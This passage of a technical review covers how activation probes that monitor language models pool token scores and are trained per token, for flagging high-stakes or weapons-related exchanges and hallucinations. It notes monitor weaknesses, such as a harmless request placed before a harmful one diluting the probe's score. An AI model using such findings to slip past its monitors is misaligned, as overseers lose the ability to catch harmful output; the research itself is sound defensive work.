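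Hazenoot and colleagues also tested whether scores reflect how much of a text concerns a theme. They built ten-sentence paragraphs with 0 to 10 sentences on the theme and measured the rank correlation between the score and that number. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for the mean-pooled probe. The mean tracked the number of sentences better than the maximum in five of the six cases where max pooling had been the most accurate rule on validation data. On governance with Qwen-3-8B, the correlation was 0.82 for the mean and 0.61 for the maximum. This is expected because one strong sentence can raise the maximum almost as much as ten can. If reviewers need to see the conversations with the most harmful material first, a monitor can use the maximum to decide which to flag and the mean to rank them.

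## Learning which tokens to weight

Mean pooling weights every token equally, and max pooling uses only the highest-scoring token. The weights can also depend on the activations, so that some tokens count more than others without any single token deciding the result. Softmax pooling computes these weights from the probe's existing scores, while attention pooling learns them separately.

### Softmax pooling

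Softmax pooling gives token t the weight

a_t = e^(s_t/φ) / (e^(s_1/φ) + … + e^(s_n/φ))

and gives the response the score a_1·s_1 + … + a_n·s_n. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The constant φ is the temperature. At a very high temperature all the exponents are close to 0, every weight is close to 1/n, and the result is the mean. At a temperature close to 0 the highest-scoring token takes almost all the weight, and the result is the maximum. The table shows the change for the two responses in the ten-token example.

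| Rule | A (harmful) | B (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 3 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 3.61 | 2.71 |
| Softmax, φ = 2 | 2.41 | 0.88 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | 0.53 | −0.84 |
| Softmax, φ = 50 | −0.51 | −1.45 |
| Mean | −0.6 | −1.5 |

With a threshold of 0, only φ = 5 classifies both responses correctly. That value would not suit a probe whose scores are on a different scale. If the probe's weights were ten times as large, φ = 5 would spread the weight over the tokens exactly as φ = 0.5 does now. Training can enlarge the probe's weights, so how sharply the probe concentrates on its highest-scoring tokens can change even when φ is set in advance.

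Softmax pooling still dilutes a short signal as responses get longer, but more slowly than the mean does. If one token scores g above n − 1 equally scored background tokens, it gets half the total weight when g = φ·ln(n − 1), where φ is the softmax temperature. At φ = 1, g must be 4.6 for a 100-token response and 9.2 for a 10,000-token one.

### Attention pooling

Softmax pooling can only emphasise tokens that score high. Attention pooling removes this restriction by learning two vectors, a query q that sets the weights and a value vector v that sets the scores:

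score = Σ e^(q·h_t) (v·h_t) / Σ e^(q·h_t)

Both sums run over the tokens in the mask, and any bias is added at the end. Training adjusts q and v together from response-level labels. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 entries, so q and v have 16,384 weights in total, compared with 8,192 for a probe with a single vector.

McKenzie and colleagues give an example in which the two vectors rank tokens differently. "Jammer" has the highest value score, but "research" and "purposes" receive more attention and have low value scores, so the probe classifies the text as low-stakes. Softmax pooling could not have put more weight on those two words than on "jammer".

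Several simpler pooling rules are special cases. If q is zero, all tokens are weighted equally, which gives the mean. If q = v/φ, the result is softmax pooling. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, starts training with q at zero, so its probes begin as mean pooling. It also adds a learned position term p·t to the exponent. With q at zero, each token then has e^p times the weight of the one before it. If p is positive, this is an exponential average that favours recent tokens. If p is very large, nearly all the weight is on the last token.

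### Several heads, MultiMax and sliding windows

One query produces one set of weights. A probe with several heads has a separate query and value vector for each head and adds up the results, so one head can emphasise words that name a target and another words that describe a method. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, whose output for token t is y_t, and then compute

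score = Σ_heads [ Σ_t e^(q_h·y_t) (v_h·y_t) / Σ_t e^(q_h·y_t) ]

Their MultiMax rule drops the queries when the probe is in use:

score = Σ_heads max_t (v_h·y_t)

Like a running maximum, this score never falls during generation and is sensitive to stray high values. The hard maximum is used at inference, but training sometimes uses a softmax instead, which lets every token influence the weights, whereas a hard maximum trains each head on only one token per text.

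A third design takes the attention-weighted average inside a sliding window of w tokens. For one head, the average for the window ending at token t is

z_t = Σ e^(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j), with j running from t − w + 1 to t

and the score is the highest z_t. The default is ten tokens and ten heads. Kramár and colleagues developed MultiMax and the windowed rule after finding that ordinary attention raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and the discussion of thresholds gives the measurements.

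Windowed attention rescales the weights to add up to 1 inside each window, so a passage that ordinary attention would almost ignore can trigger an alarm. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a harmless quotation each have a weight of 0.0001 in the average over the whole text. Together they have 0.1% of the total weight, but in the window that contains only those ten tokens, they have 100%.

### Running the probe during generation

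It might seem that each new token forces the probe to recompute all the weights, since they have to add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that this is unnecessary and give a cheap method. The activations of earlier tokens don't change, so the probe only needs to keep the two sums from the attention formula, a numerator N and a denominator D:

N_t = N_(t−1) + e^(q·h_t) (v·h_t)

D_t = D_(t−1) + e^(q·h_t)

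The current score is N_t/D_t. For example, three tokens might have exponents 0, 2 and 0 and values −1, 4 and −1. After the first token, N is −1 and D is 1, so the score is −1. The second token adds 29.56 to N and 7.39 to D, raising the score to 3.40, and the third lowers it to 2.93. A 10,000-token response takes 10,000 such updates, compared with about 50 million terms if the probe recomputed the sums from the start at every token. A probe with several heads keeps one pair of sums for each head.

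Large exponents can overflow the number format. The usual remedy is to store the highest exponent so far, subtract it from all the others, and rescale both sums whenever a higher one arrives. For the windowed rule, the probe stores the last w pairs of terms.

The running score can rise above the threshold and fall back, as a running mean can. It is also unreliable at the start. The first token has a weight of 1 when it is the only token, whatever its query score, so a word that would get little weight in a finished reply determines the whole score. Waiting for a minimum number of tokens, or including partial replies in the training data, would reduce this problem.

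### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these rules for monitoring. They trained probes to recognise high-stakes interactions, where the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages, varying in tone and ranging from about 20 to 200 words. The team dropped examples with ambiguous stakes and those that a classifier based on word counts could recognise from telltale words such as "trivial".

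They tested the probes on six outside datasets: Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, tool-use conversations (ToolACE), medical transcriptions (MT Samples), doctor–patient dialogues (MTS Dialog), posts about mental health, and red-teaming prompts in several languages (Aya). Each had equal numbers of high- and low-stakes texts. GPT-4o also labelled these texts, so the probes may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's labelling of high-stakes texts, although the team's manual labels agreed well with GPT-4o's.

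The six pooling rules were the mean, the maximum, the last token, the maximum of a 40-token rolling mean, softmax with φ = 5, and attention with one head. The team trained each probe with three random seeds. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but softmax did slightly better on the test data. The last token consistently did poorly.

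Mean pooling performed best on small training sets, and attention and softmax pooling overtook it only with enough examples. Someone training a probe on a few hundred labelled conversations therefore has little reason to start with attention.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and that only the three leading rules take every token into account. The last token's poor result only partly fits this explanation, because its activation can draw on the whole conversation. The result suggests that access to the context was not enough at the layer they used.

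MTS Dialog is an exception, since both rules based on a maximum nearly matched the best methods there. The team suggests that high stakes in that dataset may depend on specific words, which is plausible for medical dialogue, where one symptom can determine whether the stakes are high. But the reasoning is circular unless someone separately measures how widely the signal is spread. One way would be to replace the word that produced each highest score with a neutral one, run the model again and see how far the mean-pooled score falls. The near tie is also weak evidence because MTS Dialog is the smallest of the six datasets. With 86 conversations in its test split, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.035.

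Text length may also explain why the maximum performed poorly elsewhere. The training texts were short, while texts in the study ran up to 4,000 tokens, and a maximum tends to rise with length regardless of the stakes. The three leading methods may also be more alike than they appear, because softmax at φ = 5 is close to the mean if token scores differ by much less than 5.

At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probes' detection rates at this false positive rate were low on every dataset except MT Samples. The AUROC comparison is less certain because the paper gives two averages for the same prompted Llama-3.3-70B monitor, 0.929 and 0.970. The attention probe reached 0.916, so it trails by either 0.013 or 0.054. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.887 and the prompted model scored either 0.877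 or 0.916, so it is unclear which was better.

Hand-written prompts exposed some failures of the attention probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it once the team removed "emergency". Placing a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a question about how to harass people in the street lowered the probe's score, so the learned weights had not removed the dilution that affects a plain average.

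### Attention compared with simpler rules

EleutherAI tested attention with one, two and eight heads on activations from two small Gemma models. The first group of 11 datasets covered tasks such as identifying jailbreak prompts, banking queries and news topics, and the second group came from earlier work called *Neurons In A Haystack*. Averaging over tokens generally worked better than using only the last token on the first group, and the reverse was generally true on the second.

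Attention probes with eight heads beat mean-pooled probes on most datasets in the first group. Those with one head gave mixed results, even against a mean-pooled probe that EleutherAI had trained with a weaker optimiser. On the second group, results were noisy, and probes with eight heads were not clearly better than last-token probes. An attention probe with a large enough position term acts as a last-token probe, but training did not reliably produce this behaviour.

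Part of attention's apparent advantage comes from the choice of optimiser. EleutherAI trained the attention probes with AdamW, a standard method for neural networks, and the simpler probes with LBFGS, which suits small problems such as logistic regression. Attention with eight heads beat the mean-pooled probes in every comparison when those were also trained with AdamW, but lost some comparisons when they were trained with LBFGS. A fair test of learned weights therefore needs a baseline trained as well as possible. EleutherAI describes attention as mostly comparable to the mean or the last token, whichever is better on the dataset.

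*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer failure in a comparison of one-head attention with a matched mean-pooled probe, on six models and two datasets of harmful and harmless replies. When the training data was left unbalanced, attention consistently had a much lower AUROC. The paper suggests that when positive examples are rare, training does little to make the query pick out the tokens that matter in them. The features may also have favoured mean pooling, because they measured each token's activation by its angle to the averaged activations of 600 reference texts.

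Learned weights did much better in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026), where probes classified user prompts as safe or unsafe. The probes first combine the tokens within each layer, then combine the layers. Direct pooling takes a mean or maximum in both steps. A scoring gate instead learns a weight for each token and each layer. The largest version uses self-attention, which compares every token with every other, and has up to 35 million parameters. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a classifier catches most unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms.

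| Test data and model | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat, GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| ToxicChat, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat, Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

The order is the same in every row, and the gap is widest where the test data differs from the training data. But the gate and self-attention also learn to weight the layers, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from weighting tokens. The larger probes also take longer to run. On Llama-3.2-3B, the time per prompt rose from 26 milliseconds without a probe to 31 with the gate and 40 with self-attention. Running Llama Guard 3 first raised it to 123.

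### Fixation on one token

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained small language models on simple stories and used probes to predict each story's theme, topic, style and narrative feature. They tried three ways to combine a story's activations. Averaging performed poorly, probably because it could not filter out uninformative tokens. Softmax weights from a learned vector, which this report calls attention pooling, often concentrated on a single token. The best rule by far gave each token the weight (p·h_t)/n, where p is a learned vector, and did not require the weights to add up to 1.

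The exponential in the softmax makes it easy to put nearly all the weight on one token. A token whose exponent is 10 above another's has about 22,000 times its weight, and training can produce such a gap by enlarging the query. One token is a poor summary of a theme that runs through a whole story. The scoring gate that Meyoyan and Del Corro use limits the concentration by keeping every exponent between −1 and 1. No token can then have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, or more than about 7% of the total in a 100-token prompt. The same limit would dilute a signal carried by one or two words.

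With the rule that worked best on the stories, a linear probe's score is the average of (p·h_t)(v·h_t) over the tokens. Because it multiplies two readings of each activation, it measures whether two features of a token tend to rise together. Covariance pooling extends this to many pairs of features. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* defines it as

C = (1/n) Σ (L·h_t)(R·h_t)ᵀ

where L and R each reduce an activation to k numbers. C is then a k-by-k table of average products, and a linear layer turns it into a score. Suppose one text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so mean pooling cannot tell them apart, but the average products are 1 and −1.

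The forecasting study used mean pooling, one-head attention and covariance pooling with k = 64 to predict whether a language model's forecast of a news event would be correct. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, attention ranked correct and incorrect forecasts about as well as covariance pooling did, but its probabilities were persistently overconfident. The chosen covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.756. Its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct forecasts by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the model's own stated probabilities.

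The ranking differed on other models. On GLM-4.7-Flash, covariance pooling had the highest AUROC, 0.790, but the study's preferred probe used mean pooling, with an AUROC of 0.768 and a calibration error of 0.054. On GLM-4.5-Air, the study's main result came from an attention probe, with an AUROC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.102. On mathematics problems, the reported probes used only the last token before the answer.

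These differences are small relative to what the experiment can resolve. On the Eternis model, the team compared 756 combinations of three pooling rules, 36 layers and seven points in the reasoning, with one random seed. They used the same test forecasts for this comparison and for the headline result, so the best combination's figures are probably somewhat too good. Overconfidence matters when another part of the system treats the output as a probability. It matters less for a monitor that only compares scores with a threshold, since the builder can set the threshold from validation data.

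### Overfitting and random seeds

An attention probe can overfit in a way that a mean-pooled probe cannot. With few positive examples, the query may learn to pick out a name or phrase that happens to occur in them, and the value vector then only has to recognise that phrase for the probe to do very well on the training data. More examples help, as does stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting on validation data after 1,000 passes through their training set. They had more trouble with new kinds of input, such as long texts, and a validation set resembling the training data would not reveal that problem.

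Learned weights also make the result depend on the random seed. Regularised logistic regression on averaged activations has a single best solution, so training to convergence gives the same probe from any starting point. In an attention probe, the query and value vectors depend on each other, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. Kramár and colleagues found high variation between seeds, especially for probes with a neural network. They trained probes with many seeds and kept those that did best on validation data, which also improved results on test data.

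Bajwa and Poesio instead train three attention probes and average their scores, which gives the same result as one probe with three heads whose outputs are divided by three. Averaging avoids having to choose the best probe and takes little extra compute. When comparing pooling rules, a builder should give each rule the same number of seeds and treat any difference smaller than the spread between seeds as a tie.

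### What attention weights can explain

The tokens with the largest attention weights are not necessarily the reason for the verdict, even within the probe, because each token contributes its weight times its value. A token with half the total weight and a value of 0 adds nothing to the sum.

The product can mislead too. If a token with weight a and value v is left out of an average whose score is S, the remaining weights grow to fill the gap, and the score changes by

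a(S − v)/(1 − a)

A token can have half the weight and still make no difference if its value equals the overall score, because the other tokens would give the same score without it. To find which activations the score depends on, a reviewer should compute how much the score changes when each token is left out in turn.

A heavy weight on a token doesn't identify the words responsible for the probe's score. Each activation already contains information from earlier tokens, so a heavy weight on a full stop may reflect a threat two sentences before it. Leaving the full stop out of the average would lower the score, but deleting it from the text might not. Training with another seed can also shift the weight to a different token that carries the same information, without changing the probe's classification.

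Weights are still useful for finding words that may affect the probe's score. EleutherAI found some patterns informative, such as heavy weights on gender-related words in a set of biographies. To test a candidate word, the builder has to change the text and run the language model again, as McKenzie and colleagues did when they removed "emergency". Replacing the word with a neutral one of the same type is safer than deleting it, because a deletion can make the sentence ungrammatical, which can itself change the score. Replacing a few randomly chosen words in the same text shows how much the score changes from editing alone.

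## Training a per-token probe, including for use during generation

Attention weights can show a reviewer which words to test, but some monitors need a score at each token that is meaningful by itself. A reviewer may want to see which words of an answer are false, and a service provider may want to stop a harmful reply while the model is still writing it. Training a probe for this requires a target for every token, but most datasets have only one label per response.

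### Copying the label to every token

The easiest way to label tokens is to copy the response's label to each one, but this trains the probe to treat harmless words in a bad response as bad. For example, the first five words of "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is London" have identical activations, so the training data contains each activation twice, labelled true once and false once. The logistic loss on these tokens is lowest when the probe outputs 0.5, the share of positive examples.

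Real responses rarely begin with the same words, but when their activations are similar, the probe still learns to estimate how often texts with similar beginnings turn out to be bad. When every token in a 100-token response is labeled positive but only five are bad, 95 of the 100 positive labels are on harmless tokens. If harmful and harmless responses in the training data tend to be about different subjects, the probe can fit those 95 labels best by detecting the subject.

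Copying the response's label to every token is a problem only for harmful responses, because every token of a harmless response is harmless. The alternatives therefore differ mainly in how they treat harmful responses.

A forum post, *Try training token-level probes*, compares four ways of training logistic-regression probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using a small set of questions that each have a correct and a wrong answer. Probes trained on the mean activation and on the last token did about equally well, and a probe trained on every token, with the statement's label copied to each, did badly. For the fourth probe, Claude 3.5 Haiku marked which tokens were wrong in about 100 examples. In most cases, this probe gave high scores only to the wrong words, and it beat the mean-activation probe at classifying whole statements.

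The post describes a brief project, and its author lists several limits. The probes for whole statements had different test sets, the author chose the regularisation strength on test data, and a quick trial on statements in another format gave mostly poor results. The author also dropped the roughly 30% of wrong answers in which Haiku had marked nothing, which may have left easier examples. Claude wrote all the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a probe detects a model's own intention to deceive.

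Even perfect token labels can depend on later text that the probe has no access to. For example, "The human heart has two" begins a true sentence if the next word is "atria" and a false one if it is "chambers". An annotator who has read the whole false sentence might mark "two" as the error, but the model's activation at "two" does not depend on the word that follows.

### Labelling the bad spans

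Human annotators can mark the exact words that are false or harmful, but this is slow, so recent work often uses a language model instead. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a critic model lists the incorrect fragments of each answer. It sometimes paraphrases or expands a fragment, so the method restores the original wording before matching it to tokens. The critic also reviews each answer several times, so the labels depend less on any one review.

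*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) labels entities such as names, dates and citations instead of whole claims. An entity has clear boundaries, and a probe can score it as soon as the model has written it, whereas a claim may need the rest of the sentence. The researchers had models write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for evidence on each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted entities in the last two groups as hallucinated.

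The team checked these labels in two ways. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities, but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The team also inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

False flags matter most when errors are rare. If 10% of 1,000 entities were wrong, these rates would produce 81 correct error labels and 142 false ones. If 30% were wrong, they would produce 242 correct error labels and 111 false ones. A model's own errors may be easier or harder to find than inserted ones, so anyone using such a pipeline should have people check a sample of the labels, including entities labeled as correct.

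### Which token in the span carries the signal

Giving every token in a wrong span the same label assumes that all of them carry the signal. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with the hallucinated spans marked, by measuring how uncertain four open models were when choosing each token. This uncertainty separated hallucinated tokens from others with an AUROC of nearly 0.8 at the first token of a hallucinated span, but only slightly above 0.5 at later tokens in the span.

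A plausible reason is that the model makes its uncertain choice at the start of a name and then only has to complete it. Once it has written "Jona", "than" is easy to predict whether or not Jonathan is the right person. However, the result varied a lot between responses, and Snel and Oh measured it from the model's output probabilities, not with probes. They suggest that activations might show the effect even more strongly, but did not test this.

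Output uncertainty is highest at the first token of a span, but that may not be the best token for a probe. Orgad and colleagues found that the last token of an exact answer worked better than the first. Both findings can be correct, because output uncertainty reflects the choice the model is about to make, while the activation at the end of a name can reflect the complete name. High uncertainty at the first token of each span is therefore not enough reason to train a probe on that token alone.

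Obeso and colleagues leave the choice of token to training. They point out that in a span such as "born in 2002", only the last token may be wrong. Their loss combines a term for individual tokens with a term for whole spans:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ_t c_t · BCE(y_t, p_t) + ω Σ_spans BCE(y_span, highest p_t in the span)

Here p_t is the probe's output for token t after the sigmoid. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, which equals −ln p for a positive label and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. Tokens outside the entities have label 0. The weight c_t is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, because otherwise the many tokens outside the entities would dominate the sum.

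Suppose the three tokens of a wrong span have outputs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The individual losses add up to 4.71 before weighting, mostly from the two low outputs, while the span loss is only 0.11 because it uses only the highest output. If the same span were correct, the span loss would be 2.30, and training would lower the 0.9 output. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the loss depends on every token's output at first and only on the highest output in each span by the end.

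*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar combination with a nonlinear probe. It replaces the hard maximum with a softer rule and gives less weight to tokens the probe classifies easily.

### What span labels achieved

The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B, with the share of errors detected at a 10% false positive rate in brackets. The uncertainty column shows the highest AUROC among three measures based on output probabilities or repeated sampling. For the last column, Obeso and colleagues also trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the language model.

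| Test data | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.714 (39%) | 0.867 (65%) | 0.905 (72%) |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.647 (24%) | 0.873 (65%) | 0.906 (71%) |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.842 (55%) | 0.948 (86%) | 0.983 (95%) |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.793 (40%) | 0.864 (69%) | 0.875 (65%) |

The linear probe's lead is largest on long answers. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, uncertainty measures slightly outperformed it on TriviaQA and MATH. The adapters help, but they change the model that writes the answers. Penalizing changes to next-token predictions kept Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour almost the same while preserving most of the adapters' gain.

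Linear probes trained only on short answers remained about 0.10 AUROC behind on long ones, no matter how many short examples they had. The gap was less than 0.05 for probes trained on long answers and tested on short ones.

The figures for long answers are weak evidence about false alarms on ordinary words, because the test scores only the entities that Claude had marked. A monitor in use has no such marks and has to score every token. Training doesn't fully prepare the probe for this either, because the loss no longer covers tokens outside the marked entities once ω reaches 1. The MATH result is closer to real use, since the team scored each solution by its highest token score.

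Many factual errors contain no incorrect entity. For example, a sentence may name a real person and a real company but invent a connection between them. The pipeline sometimes marks a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues consider these errors a central limitation of their approach.

### Multiple-instance learning

A builder without span labels can use multiple-instance learning, which treats each response as a bag of tokens and assumes two things:

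- A bad response contains at least one bad token, but nobody knows which.
- A good response contains none.

The assumption fits an error like a wrong date better than it fits a harmful plan whose steps are each harmless. *Safe responses matter* (2026) relaxes the assumption for harmful outputs by treating a response as harmful when enough of its tokens show signs of harm. Its classifier uses a form of attention pooling to find those tokens.

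Multiple-instance learning uses a pooling rule to combine the token scores into one score for the bag, then applies the loss once, to that score. Suppose a harmful response has two tokens with scores of 6 and −2. With copied labels, the average loss is 1.06, nearly all of it from the second token, so training keeps pushing that token's score up. With mean pooling, the response scores 2 and the loss is only 0.13, so the second token can keep its low score.

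The pooling rule determines which token scores training adjusts. Mean pooling divides the gradient equally among all token scores, max pooling sends it all to the highest score, and averaging the top k scores divides it equally among those k. Computing the loss after pooling avoids copying the label to every token, but it doesn't guarantee useful token scores. In the forum post, the mean-pooled probe classified statements well but often highlighted the wrong words.

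### How HaMI selects tokens

HaMI, the detector of factual errors from *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, learns to score tokens and to select them at the same time. Each training step compares hallucinated responses with correct ones:

1. A small neural network gives every token a score between 0 and 1.
2. In each response of n tokens, HaMI selects the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is 0.1·n rounded down, plus 1.
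3. It averages the selected scores in each response.
4. The loss is 1 − (average for the hallucinated response) + (average for the correct response).

For two 12-token responses, k is 2. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.7 in the hallucinated response and 0.4 and 0.2 in the correct one, the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. Training raises the first pair of scores and lowers the second pair. Selecting the highest scores in correct responses matters because those tokens are the most likely to cause false alarms.

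HaMI adds a smoothness term, (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁)², where sᵢ is the score of token i, to penalise differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens. This makes sense if evidence of an error spreads to the tokens around it, but it discourages isolated high scores. A single token at 1 between neighbours at 0 adds 2 to the summed penalty, while raising the score of a hallucinated response from 0 to 1 lowers the main loss by only 1. A builder who expects one-token errors should therefore average the penalty over the response or give it a small weight.

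The table gives AUROCs averaged over four sets of short questions. SAPLMA, an earlier detector, classifies the last token with a somewhat deeper network. The last column shows HaMI's full version, which also samples several answers to each question and multiplies the activations by a factor that is larger when the answers agree more.

| Model | SAPLMA (last token) | HaMI | HaMI with answer agreement |
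|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.845 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.770 | 0.814 | 0.834 |

Without the extra answers, HaMI's lead over the last token is small on the first two models. It is larger on Llama-3.3-70B, mainly because SAPLMA did poorly on one dataset, SQuAD. Selecting tokens helped less than the extra answers in three of the four cases where Niu and colleagues measured both. On trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, token selection added 0.007 over the last token, and answer agreement added 0.043. Generating and comparing the extra answers took about 8 seconds per question on the 8B model and 46 seconds on the 70B model.

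*Max-pooling Network Revisited* later found that HaMI without the extra answers usually performed worse than mean pooling, which further weakens the case for HaMI's selection rule. On long factual answers, using agreement between samples changed HaMI's AUROC by at most 0.008. One likely reason is that two long answers rarely make exactly the same claims, so agreement is a poor indicator of whether either is correct.

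HaMI's results stayed stable when Niu and colleagues varied k by changing the share of tokens selected from 0 to 20%, where 0 means the single highest-scoring token. But the answers in their length analysis averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, so even 20% was usually no more than four tokens. On a 1,000-token response, the same range would run from one token to 201, and the choice of k could matter much more.

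### Training for a verdict at every token

HaMI learns from complete responses, but a monitor that can interrupt a reply has to keep judging the reply as it is generated. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for this purpose at Anthropic. It detects exchanges that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each exchange, made up of the user's input and the model's reply, has one label.

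The probe first averages its scores over the last M tokens:

z_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−M+1))/M

It then computes a loss at every position and takes a weighted sum:

loss = Σ_t a_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with a_t = e^(z_t/φ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/φ)

The label y is the same at every position, as with copied labels, but the weights a_t are much larger where the averaged score is high. The constant φ is the temperature, as in softmax pooling. Cunningham and colleagues used M = 16 and φ = 1. The sums begin at token M so every average covers a full window. A text shorter than M tokens gets a single average.

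The table shows the loss for three positions with averaged scores of −3, −1 and 3.

| Averaged score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 1.8% | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.08 | 2.99 |
| With equal weights | | 1.47 | 1.14 |

Suppose the exchange is harmful and the harm appears only at the third position. Equal weights give a loss of 1.47, mostly because the probe gave low scores to text that was still harmless. The weighted loss is only 0.08, so training does little to raise those low scores. If the exchange is instead harmless, the high score at the third position is a false alarm, and the weighted loss of 2.99 penalises it heavily. This heavy penalty suits a monitor that stops a reply at the first alarm, because a single false alarm blocks the rest of the reply.

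If the probe starts with weights near zero, all its scores are similar and every position counts about equally in the loss. Training therefore starts out much like training on copied labels, then concentrates on high-scoring positions as the scores spread out. The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues uses similar weights to average the scores, then computes one loss for the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues weight the losses instead, because their probe must give a usable score at each position.

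When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window for convenience. An α of about 0.12 gives it the same average delay as the window. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* used α = 0.1 when comparing this method with others. The exponential average and the window average are not identical, and Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the exponential one.

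### Which parts of the method mattered

Cunningham and colleagues tested versions of the probe on about 7,000 attempts to get weapons-related information out of a model, all from attackers whose exchanges were not used in training. They set each version's threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then measured the share of attacks that obtained harmful information without triggering an alarm.

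- Smoothing and weighting: the probe without either did worst. Adding one of them helped, and using both gave the best result.
- Window width: results improved up to about M = 16 and got worse with wider windows.
- Layers: the best probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and let about 1.4% of attacks through. Versions with fewer layers did worse.
- Other losses: the team also trained probes on the highest score so far, either from the start or with a gradual shift from individual scores. Both did worse than the weighted loss.

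The result for the highest score so far is surprising at first, because the monitor acts on that score. The problem is probably that a maximum trains the probe on only one position at a time. If an irrelevant word scores highest early in training, the probe learns from that word instead of the harmful passage. The weighted loss still concentrates on high scores, but several positions contribute to it. The gradual shift resembles the loss that Obeso and colleagues use, but their spans are short and already labelled, so a poor choice of token does less damage.

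These tests cover one model and one kind of harm, and the best window width probably depends on how long harmful passages are. All versions probably also used the moving average during evaluation, so part of the benefit of smoothing in training may come from training the probe on scores similar to those used to evaluate it. On these attacks, the best probe performed nearly as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

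### More checks, more false alarms

If a monitor checks every token and stops the response at the first score above a threshold, its decision depends on the maximum score, so each additional token of a harmless response is another chance for a false alarm. Averaging in later low scores can't correct a false alarm, because the monitor has already stopped the response.

Skipping every second check removes few independent chances for error, because two neighbouring 16-token windows share 15 tokens and their scores are usually similar. Checking every 16 tokens would avoid overlap, but it could delay an alarm by up to 15 tokens and might split a short harmful passage between two windows. Whatever the interval, the builder should set the threshold from the highest score that each complete harmless response reaches, not from the scores of individual tokens.

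Obeso and colleagues tried stopping an answer as soon as any token's probe score crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The team considers this loss too large for practical use.

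AUROC also doesn't measure whether an alarm comes early enough. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared 26 strategies for training a probe to warn before a response degenerates. The strategies differed in two ways, one of which was the choice of training positions. AUROC varied little, but the coverage of early warnings varied several-fold. The selected strategy trained the probe on a 512-token window centred on the point where a response began to fail, and on a randomly placed window in each healthy response. A builder who needs early alarms should therefore label where the problem begins and measure how many alarms come before it.

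### Score the probe as you trained it

A probe's scores are only comparable on the kind of input it was trained on. A probe trained on the last token should be used to score the last token, and a probe that must flag content at any position needs training on all positions.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* provides the clearest measurement. It fitted directions at the last token and used them to score texts in two ways. The table gives the AUROCs on TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews.

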